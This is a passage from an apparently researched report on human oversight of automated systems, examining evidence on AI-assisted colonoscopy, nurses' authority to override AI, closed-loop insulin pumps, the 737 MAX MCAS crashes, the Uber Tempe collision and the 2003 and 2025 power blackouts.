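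This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. That freed capacity for other patients, and the centres carried out almost twice as many of the colonoscopies under study in the second period. The later patients had a median age of 59 rather than 62, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the busier schedule led to quicker examinations.

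The results with AI are also hard to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' own performance. They add that such a decline could have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, if doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to AI. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

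Even if AI did cause the fall, loss of skill is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and stayed in practice, performing nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI. More plausibly, they searched less actively because they had come to expect the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI.

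In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors, with AI helping to detect polyps, may have put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish data offer little support for this, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The steady number is still reassuring, because it gives no sign that doctors missed more of these adenomas, which are the most worrying kind.

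van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

Yuichi Mori also worked on a later Norwegian study, which found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

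| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors had a statistically significant gain while using AI. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible. These doctors also had no measurable gain from AI, and may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

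The two studies also measured doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation because its doctors kept using AI in some rooms and not in others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates did not change. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

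Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. That seems right, since there is some evidence that doctors who are used to AI look less carefully on days without it, but better evidence against a large, permanent loss of skill. None of these studies is a strong test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors had much more practice than a nurse who takes over a ventilator once in seven years. They often worked unaided and found polyps or adenomas in at least a fifth of their patients.

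### What an override needs

Some doctors who use AI in colonoscopy can easily refuse it. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software because its frequent false marks distracted them and they doubted that it found much they would have missed. Several tried it again every few months. These doctors could turn the software off, were free to do so and had the skill to work without it. However, the sample is small, and they may have given up some useful detections.

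A nurse who supervises an infusion pump needs to be able to set the rate by hand as well as stop the pump, because stopping a drug that is maintaining the patient's blood pressure may kill the patient. The manual control has to keep working when the software fails.

She also needs permission to change the dose without first finding a doctor. A hospital could authorise her in advance to return to a specified dose and call the doctor afterwards.

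When a machine switches to manual control, someone has to do the work it was doing. Suppose a software fault puts six pumps under manual control, and each patient needs a 2-minute check every 10 minutes. That makes 12 minutes of work in every 10, so one nurse could not manage all six pumps, even though she might easily manage any one of them.

Finally, the hospital must not punish a nurse for refusing a dose if the refusal was reasonable at the time. If approving a wrong dose would do ten times as much harm as refusing a correct one, she should refuse whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If she refuses doses that are 20% likely to be wrong, about four out of five refusals will prove unnecessary, but all will have been justified. If her manager counts each unnecessary refusal against her, she will learn to approve everything.

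### Nurses' accounts of their authority

The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant.

Many nurses say they have limited authority over their hospitals' AI systems. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a US union, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). These nurses may still have been free to ignore a score and call a doctor, so the figure does not show that 40% could not override the system. A hospital may also have good reason to preserve the original score, provided nurses can record their disagreement beside it. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, so its survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is nationally.

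*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse called Susan, who has to work a shift she asked not to work because all week she could find nobody who could override the hospital's AI scheduling system. During the shift, she deals with at least eight kinds of AI and corrects errors in AI-generated notes and orders.

Susan is fictional, and Wells and Park describe her day as a composite of real nurses' experiences, so it illustrates a problem but does not document an actual case. Their inventory of AI tools draws on focus groups with nurses, industry and news sources, and feedback from a workshop. Focus groups are good for finding out that something happens, but not how often. Wells and Park also say that nurses often have to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors, but they cite the union's 2024 survey and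 a Scientific American article for this, so their claim should not count as independent confirmation of the survey.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports a more favourable account from Epic, which says studies in clinical settings found that its sepsis model improved outcomes. Even if the model does help patients on average, nurses may still be unable to overrule it when it is wrong.

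Wells and Park argue that AI is reorganising nurses' work, but the consultancy McKinsey describes it as mostly an add-on that has left the fundamentals of care largely unchanged. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* draws on a survey of more than 500 US nurses. Nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier, and nurses expressed strong belief in the technology's potential. Both accounts may be accurate for different hospitals, and nurses who are optimistic about AI may still have no way to override it.

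Susan's complaint is about a work schedule rather than a medical device, but schedules determine how many nurses are near enough to respond. Mills Rodrigo reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that National Nurses United would rather have more nurses than more AI, and wants federal law to set staffing ratios. More staff would shorten some delays, but in the pump example, an extra nurse who arrived in 1 minute instead of 4 would reduce the total only from 14 minutes to 11, and the patient would still be harmed.

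## Automated insulin delivery, where no one approves each dose

People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin, usually have no nurse nearby to step in. Many wear a pump that adjusts its own insulin dose every few minutes, day and night. In randomised trials, these pumps have kept glucose in a healthy range for longer than users managed by setting the doses themselves, which suggests that safety does not depend on a person approving each dose.

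### The control cycle

An automated insulin delivery system is a closed-loop device that repeats four steps:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends a reading, typically every five minutes.
2. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading from the recent readings and the insulin already given.
3. The algorithm compares the prediction with a target and sets the next dose.
4. The pump delivers that dose, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

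*Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Criego, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle in Omnipod 5, a pump that sticks to the skin. It gives tiny doses every five minutes to bring glucose towards a target the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. That makes 288 decisions a day, 96 of them during an eight-hour night.

Commercial systems differ in how much they learn. Control-IQ, which runs on a Tandem pump, comes closest to a fixed algorithm because it applies the same rules to settings that the user and clinician enter. Omnipod 5, MiniMed 780G and CamAPS FX adapt somewhat by updating their estimate of the user's insulin needs from recent use. The iLet learns the most. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients* (Kumar, Aakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the iLet starts with only the user's body weight and adapts continually, and that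 neither the user nor the clinician can modify its dosing algorithms. A user who thinks the iLet gives too much insulin can take it off, but she can't correct the settings as she could on other pumps.

Most of the evidence below concerns Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX, so it supports closed-loop control more directly than it does software that learns everything from data.

### Dose limits, the fallback and the user's tasks

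Designers limit how much insulin the algorithm can give by itself. The pump also reduces or stops its background insulin when the algorithm predicts low glucose. If sensor readings stop, the pump typically returns to a preset background rate or a lower one, much like an ordinary pump.

Insulin pumps could suspend delivery automatically before full closed-loop control existed. *Biotechnology Revolution Shaping the Future of Diabetes Management* describes earlier pumps that shut off insulin if the user did not respond to a low-glucose alert, so a sleeping user did not have to approve the shutoff.

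Small doses limit the harm from a brief error. Suppose an adult uses 48 units of insulin a day and the algorithm gives half of it, in doses averaging about 0.08 units. If a fault tripled these doses for an hour, she would get 2 extra units. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra insulin could eventually take it from 140 to 60, which is low. But insulin takes hours to act fully, and the system would get dozens of new readings in that time. It could offset the whole excess by stopping background insulin for two hours.

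This correction works only if the readings are accurate. If a sensor read too high, the system would keep delivering more insulin, and only the dose limit and the user would be left to protect against an overdose. The faulty Libre 3 sensors described earlier read too low, so in a closed loop they would have led to too little insulin.

The user still has to enter meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. In Criego's trial, users started about six doses a day themselves, which made up 46.5% of children's insulin and 48.1% of adolescents' and adults'. People therefore decided on nearly half of the insulin through about 2% of the day's dosing decisions. iLet users have less to enter, only whether a meal is typical, larger or smaller than usual.

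Users also have to respond to alarms. When glucose is low, the pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given, so the user has to eat something sweet.

The user's other important task is to deal with a failed infusion set, the tubing and small needle or tube that carry insulin into the body. If the set comes loose, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat into acids. Over several hours, these can build up and cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Changing the dose won't help until someone replaces the set or injects insulin another way.

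### Closed-loop control in randomised trials

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people aged 14 or over who used either Control-IQ or a pump and glucose sensor that left the dosing to the user. According to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the Control-IQ group increased its time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The Control-IQ group's gain amounts to 2.4 hours a day. Both groups could see their glucose, so better information does not explain the improvement.

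Closed-loop control also helped children. NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a 16-week trial with 101 children, in which time in range rose from 53% to 67% with the closed loop and from 51% to 55% without it.

A smaller trial, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, tested another system in 36 adults at home without remote monitoring. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for a median of 3.5% of the time (about 50 minutes a day) when they set their own doses and 1.6% (about 23 minutes) with automation.

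*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 901 participants. Automation increased time in range by an average of 11.5 percentage points overall, 19.7 points at night and 8.5 points during the day. Nights are easier for an algorithm because nobody is eating or exercising, but they are also when a human supervisor is least useful.

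The evidence on severe events is much less clear. Severe hypoglycaemia means glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help. Steiman de Visser and colleagues pooled four trials for this outcome and found that the risk was 1.7 times as high with automation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so automation could have reduced the risk or greatly increased it.

Ketoacidosis is a greater concern. Seven of the eight cases in the pooled trials occurred with automation. More participants had automation than did not, but even allowing for that, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the risk were the same for everyone. This estimate assumes that the trials reporting ketoacidosis divided their participants in the same proportion as the whole set. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists four trials of CamAPS FX, some of which are also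 in the pool. Those four trials had five severe lows in each arm, but three cases of ketoacidosis with automation and none without.

A 2026 review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found that researchers consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to users not following instructions, rather than to the algorithm. That is plausible, but patients depend on the whole system, including an infusion set that can fail unnoticed at night. The trials are good evidence that automation improves everyday glucose control, but they are too small to show whether it prevents rare events that can be fatal.

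### Fewer severe lows than in historical data

Larger studies without a control group can count more of these events. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,157 people for up to a year after they started using Control-IQ at home. Participants answered a monthly survey about severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis.

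| Events per 100 patient-years | Control-IQ | Historical data |
|---|---|---|
| Severe lows, adults | 9.77 | 29.49 |
| Severe lows, children | 9.31 | 19.31 |
| Ketoacidosis, adults | 1.46 | 9.81 |
| Ketoacidosis, children | 1.93 | 12.81 |

The rate of severe lows in adults using Control-IQ was two thirds below the historical rate, but this difference depends heavily on how the researchers checked self-reported events. People may forget a severe low, misdate it, or disagree about what counts as needing help, so the researchers contacted participants and checked their reports against pump data and calls to Tandem. They excluded 1,194 surveys, mostly because the event did not meet the definition or had no supporting evidence. The published rates imply that only about 340 events were counted. If similar checks had removed two thirds of the historical reports, the historical adult rate would have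 fallen from 29.49 to about 9.8 and the difference would have disappeared.

However, the historical definition was narrower. It required a seizure or loss of consciousness, while Graham and colleagues also counted people who needed help because of a confused mental state. Using the same definition for both rates would probably have made the Control-IQ rate look even better.

The historical data also come from an earlier period, 2016 to 2018, and treatment has since improved in other ways. Of the people starting Control-IQ, 87% had already used a glucose sensor, which can itself help prevent severe lows. The study excluded 566 people who never uploaded data from the closed loop, and some of them may have struggled with the system. Tandem employed several of the researchers.

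In other studies, Criego and colleagues recorded 2.04 severe lows per 100 person-years with Omnipod 5, while Graham and colleagues report a rate of 18.7 in a study of Loop, an open-source system. The algorithms may differ in safety, but much of the ninefold gap is probably due to differences in who took part and how researchers counted severe lows.

Comparing the same people before and after they start using a system avoids some of these problems. McNally, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, reviewed the records of 100 adults in Sheffield who started Omnipod 5. They had eight severe lows in the year before and three in the year after, and hospital visits for high glucose or ketoacidosis fell from 15 to six. Chance could easily explain the fall from eight to three. Some patients may also have received the pump because of a bad year and would have improved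 anyway. Control-IQ probably does reduce severe lows, since trials of closed-loop systems also found less time at low glucose, but the threefold difference is not a reliable estimate of the size of the reduction.

### Device faults, sensor faults and user errors

Criego and colleagues followed 224 people who used Omnipod 5 for up to two years. After the first three months, participants reported 0.31 device deficiencies per person-month, or about one per user every three months. The pump accounted for 71.8% of them, the app or handset for 16.3%, the sensor's transmitter for 7.9% and the sensor for 4.0%. Users replace the pump every three days, so roughly one in 45 pumps had a reported problem.

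Very few of these problems led to serious harm. The rates work out to about 1,280 deficiencies, but the researchers linked only one severe event to a suspected device failure. In that case, a child developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set probably failed. The researchers judged all seven episodes of severe low blood sugar to be unrelated to the device. Two followed doses that users had started, four followed exercise, and one followed drinking alcohol with the pump in manual mode.

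"Unrelated to the device" could mislead, because even if the device worked as designed before the four exercise-related lows, its design did not prevent them. One of the researchers worked for the device's maker, and the trial had no control group. Still, the detailed causes are more informative than a count of events alone.

Results from younger children suggest infusion problems are more common than the single case of ketoacidosis implies. In *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children*, DeSalvo, Bode and colleagues (2024) followed 80 children who were under six when they started automated delivery. They recorded 52 episodes of high glucose with ketosis, a build-up of the acids that can lead to ketoacidosis, and judged 20 of them device-related. Only one child developed ketoacidosis, so families probably caught most of these problems in time. The one episode of severely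 low glucose followed a user-started dose when the child had not eaten.

Human dosing errors were also prominent in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, an analysis of more than 500,000 days of CamAPS FX use. Seven of the 11 reported severe lows appeared to follow manual requests for too much insulin. Of 13 cases of ketoacidosis, six occurred when the closed loop was not running and four involved a failed infusion set. But 11 severe lows is a rate of 0.8 per 100 person-years, well below the rate in Criego's trial, which followed participants closely, so many events probably went unreported. Users may also be less likely to report their own mistakes than a broken device.

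In Sheffield, McNally and colleagues recorded seven cases in which users chose the wrong mode or dosed incorrectly, and two more people stopped using the system because of safety concerns about user error. Four people had alarm fatigue. Fifteen of the 100 patients also injected some long-acting insulin, which clinicians prescribed partly to reduce the risk of ketoacidosis. The injected insulin keeps working when the pump fails, so it protects users who have not yet noticed the failure.

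In reports to the FDA, by contrast, broken equipment was the main problem. Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, analysed 101 reports from 2016 to 2023 and classified 26 as broken pumps, 15 as glucose measurement problems and 12 as faulty battery caps. None of their 13 categories was user error, so the analysis cannot show how often users contributed.

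| Study | Device faults | Sensor faults | User errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criego and colleagues | 88% of deficiencies (pump, app or handset) | 12% of deficiencies (sensor or transmitter) | 2 of 7 severe lows followed user-started doses |
| McNally and colleagues | 6 handset faults | 1 sensor fault | 7 cases of wrong mode or dosing |
| Ferguson and Lin | 26 broken pumps, 12 faulty battery caps | 15 glucose measurement problems | No category |

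Sensor faults look rare in the first two rows, but these counts include only problems that someone noticed.

Ferguson and Lin also tried to calculate how often each maker's devices fail. They assumed that only one event in 100 is reported to the FDA, multiplied the reports by 100, and divided by their own estimates of sales. The resulting rates per 100,000 devices were 2,771 events for Medtronic, based on 97 reports, 300 for Insulet, based on three, and 50 for Tandem, based on one.

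These rates are not usable because the makers keep their sales figures confidential, the devices had been on sale for different lengths of time, and nobody knows whether one event in 100 is the right share for any of them. Criego's 224 participants alone had more than 1,000 deficiencies with Omnipod 5, while the FDA search found three reports for an estimated 100,000 units. Many deficiencies are too minor to report, but the gap is too large for the ranking to mean much. These reports can reveal a specific fault, such as a battery cap that cuts off power. Like the reports about TruDi, they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate or establish a cause, and they leave out most failures that users corrected themselves.

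### Why approving every dose would probably be worse

No trial has compared automated insulin delivery with a system that requires the user's approval for each dose. The trials compared automated delivery with users choosing their own doses, so the argument against requiring approval has to rely partly on how the system works and what has gone wrong.

If users had to approve each dose, they would face a decision every five minutes. A user who slept for eight hours would miss 96 requests. Unless a parent or partner stayed awake to respond, the pump would have to hold its old rate, and she would lose the automatic adjustments at night, when they help most. During the day, she would probably start approving requests without checking them, and she would have little to check them against except the sensor reading the algorithm had already used.

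Requiring users to approve each dose would not have prevented most of the severe events with known causes. It would not have stopped users from giving themselves too much insulin, and it could not have repaired an infusion set. It might have helped before exercise, if users expected their glucose to fall, but many systems already let them set a temporary higher target for exercise.

The user helps more by handling what the algorithm cannot detect or fix. She knows when she is about to eat or run, can check a doubtful reading with a finger-prick, and can replace a failed infusion set. She doesn't have to do all of this perfectly. Graham and colleagues cite a trial in which, on days when they missed meal doses, children had much better glucose control with Control-IQ than with a user-controlled pump.

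Automating insulin doses without approval of each one depends on fast, direct feedback that many other AI-IoT systems lack. Every few minutes, the sensor measures the glucose level that the pump controls. With a hospital deterioration score, staff may not learn for hours or days whether it was right.

Each automatic insulin dose is also small enough for later doses to offset it. An implanted defibrillator cannot deliver a small part of a shock to see how the patient responds, and a surgeon cannot undo a cut made because a navigation screen was wrong.

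Finally, an insulin pump can fall back on a preset rate that the user and clinician already know, and a user who notices a failed infusion set usually has hours to act. The blood pressure pump in the first section has frequent readings, and its maker could limit its dose, but it has no comparable fallback. If the patient is deteriorating, the last rate may be too low and a preset rate may also be wrong, so a nurse has to be close enough to take over within minutes.

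## Human oversight in aviation, road transport, power and industry

Pilots, drivers and control-room operators also supervise automation, and some have even less time to take over than a nurse beside a failing pump. Six things affect how hard the job is: how soon an error does harm, whether the overseer has independent information, how well she is trained, how many systems she watches, whether the system has a safe state (a condition it can enter on failure without causing serious harm), and whether someone investigates failures and publishes the findings.

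Investigators in these sectors have reconstructed some accidents almost second by second, but the reports to the FDA are too incomplete for that. Most of the automation in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written. Only the Uber test car described below depended on software that had learned from data.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that the engines could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots can also move the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, which is called trimming, so that they do not have to push or pull the wheel constantly to hold the aircraft level.

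MCAS followed a fixed rule. It pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

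On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian one, according to flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

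The false reading set off several warnings at once. The captain's control column shook, which normally means the wings are about to lose lift. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's, and each difference produced its own alert. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the nose also began to drop by itself. The pilots had to work out while flying that all of this had one cause.

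The Lion Air first officer sensibly sought a second source by asking an air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar display showed. But the altitude on such a display normally comes from the aircraft's own transmission, so it can contain the same error.

MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time until the last few movements, which they did not fully counter, but they never stopped MCAS itself. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, found that MCAS took its data only from the faulty sensor and that nobody had disclosed the system. The crew therefore had to diagnose the problem without knowing that MCAS existed.

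The Ethiopian crew should have known more than the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, ordered changes to the 737 MAX flight manual. The changes described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and included instructions to turn off two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and leave them off.

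The crew discussed those switches after the second automatic movement, and the recorder data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact. The cutout switches would have blocked these, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the nose dropped. The crew had apparently identified the right cause and control, but they used the switches before correcting the trim.

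The NTSB took these details from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. The sequence of events is fairly well established, but it is less clear why each crew acted as it did.

### The crew that stopped MCAS

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault. The control column shook for the whole flight, the same readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

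After several of these movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the cutout switches, turned them back on, and turned them off again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

This crew knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did. They confirmed the source of the problem by turning the motor back on, a simple test that was possible because they could switch off the automation and fly without it. The flight is good evidence that people can correct automation they do not understand, provided they have a way to isolate it.

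Their success did not protect the next crew. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but according to KNKT, the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. Similarly, participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected much of the AI's bad advice, but few reported that it was getting worse.

One safe landing in three flights can't show how often crews correct automation errors, because investigators study accidents. The flight that landed safely is known in such detail only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Crews may have corrected many other automation errors that never led to a report.

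### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself.

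To check the classification, Boeing had pilots respond to the fault in a simulator. However, the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading that could cause it. The pilots therefore faced a moving trim wheel and a dropping nose, without the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that made the problem less clear to the accident crews.

Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could produce, and to develop cockpit tools that show pilots which action to take first. It also cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes produced a series of failure messages from which the crew could not quickly identify the problem.

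The pilots had several alerts that all demanded attention at the same moment, so they needed help deciding what to do first. Fewer false alarms would help nurses, because most alarms on a ward need no action.

Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it acts only when both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. Boeing also revised its manuals and training. The software changes limit the harm even if the crew never identifies the fault.

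### A test driver with seconds to brake

A driver usually has better independent information than a pilot, because she can look through the windscreen. She also has much less time.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision.

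The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed between vehicle, bicycle and something else. With each change, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to leave the response to the operator. Even after that second, the system would not brake at full strength unless doing so could prevent the crash, even if it would make the crash less severe.

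The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact, towards a phone streaming a video. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, though with little time to spare. The NTSB estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. Even an attentive driver might have missed the woman at first, because the car was still leaving a curve, but the woman would have been in plain sight 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time.

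The design gave the operator far less time. If she had relied on the system to alert her to the emergency, she would have had at most 1.2 seconds, which is less than the car needed to stop. She could prevent a collision only by watching the road as closely as if she were driving.

### How Uber weakened its own safeguards

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of that risk as a contributing factor. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Earlier that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch without incident.

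Five months before the collision, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator had to record events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations and a British test suggest that this braking system would have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

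After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited driving shifts to four hours and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

Such an alert may come too late to prevent a particular crash. If it had sounded in Tempe after the operator had looked down for 3 seconds, about 3 seconds would have remained before impact. She needed to be braking about 2 seconds before impact, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and press the pedal. Driver monitoring probably does more good by discouraging people from looking away. An eye-tracking camera also cannot detect whether someone who faces the road is paying attention to it.

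Ordinary drivers have the same difficulty with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need constant supervision. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes involving these systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Remote staff can advise when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, but they could not have helped in the Tempe crash, where they would have had 1.2 seconds to receive the video, understand it and send a command. The car has to handle emergencies itself, and remote staff can help only once it has stopped somewhere safe.

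Staffing then determines how long the car waits. In a hypothetical service, one assistant covers 20 cars, each needing two minutes of help an hour. She can manage those 40 minutes of work. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, perhaps blocking an ambulance.

### The 2003 blackout, when the alarms stopped

Power-grid operators can have much more time to act than drivers and still fail to use it. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across parts of the US and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces the blackout's early stages to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had stopped working. The software was conventional rather than trained on data.

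| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing warned them of the failure |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected | They had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
| 14:54 | The backup computer failed | Technical staff received an automatic page but did not tell them |
| 15:05 | The first major line failed | No alarm |
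| 15:08 | Technical staff restarted the main computer | The alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with them |
| 15:32 | The second major line failed | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The third major line failed | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator told technical staff about the alarms | They now knew that the alarms had failed |

All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, and none was carrying more than its rated power. Simulations showed that after the first failure the grid could no longer withstand certain further losses, so the operators needed to act. They had about 26 minutes before the second line failed, and 36 before the third.

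The operators also had access to accurate data, which most of the control system was still collecting, but they would have had to search many screens for it. Those screens at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and no one appears to have noticed. Neighbouring utilities, two grid coordinators and a nuclear plant also phoned to report signs of trouble.

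The calls gave the operators evidence from a source that did not share the fault, which the glucose user with the faulty sensor lacked. But the operators judged the calls against their own screens, which showed no alarms, and concluded that the callers were wrong or that the problem lay elsewhere. Independent evidence helps little if overseers trust the faulty source more, so operators need a rule for disagreements, such as checking the line directly whenever a neighbour reports that it has failed.

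Software could have given the operators a simpler warning, but FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure. A regular test signal would also have worked, because when it stopped, the operators would have known that a lack of alarms no longer meant the system was safe.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) attributes the disaster to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This is a fair point about responsibility, since managers could have had the trees cut and the alarms monitored. But more careful operators would not necessarily have prevented the blackout, because someone whose alarms have silently failed can be careful and still not know where to look.

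### The 2025 blackout, over in about 90 seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left people almost no time to intervene. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the first generators disconnected at 12:32, and both countries lost their entire electricity supply in a cascade of about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

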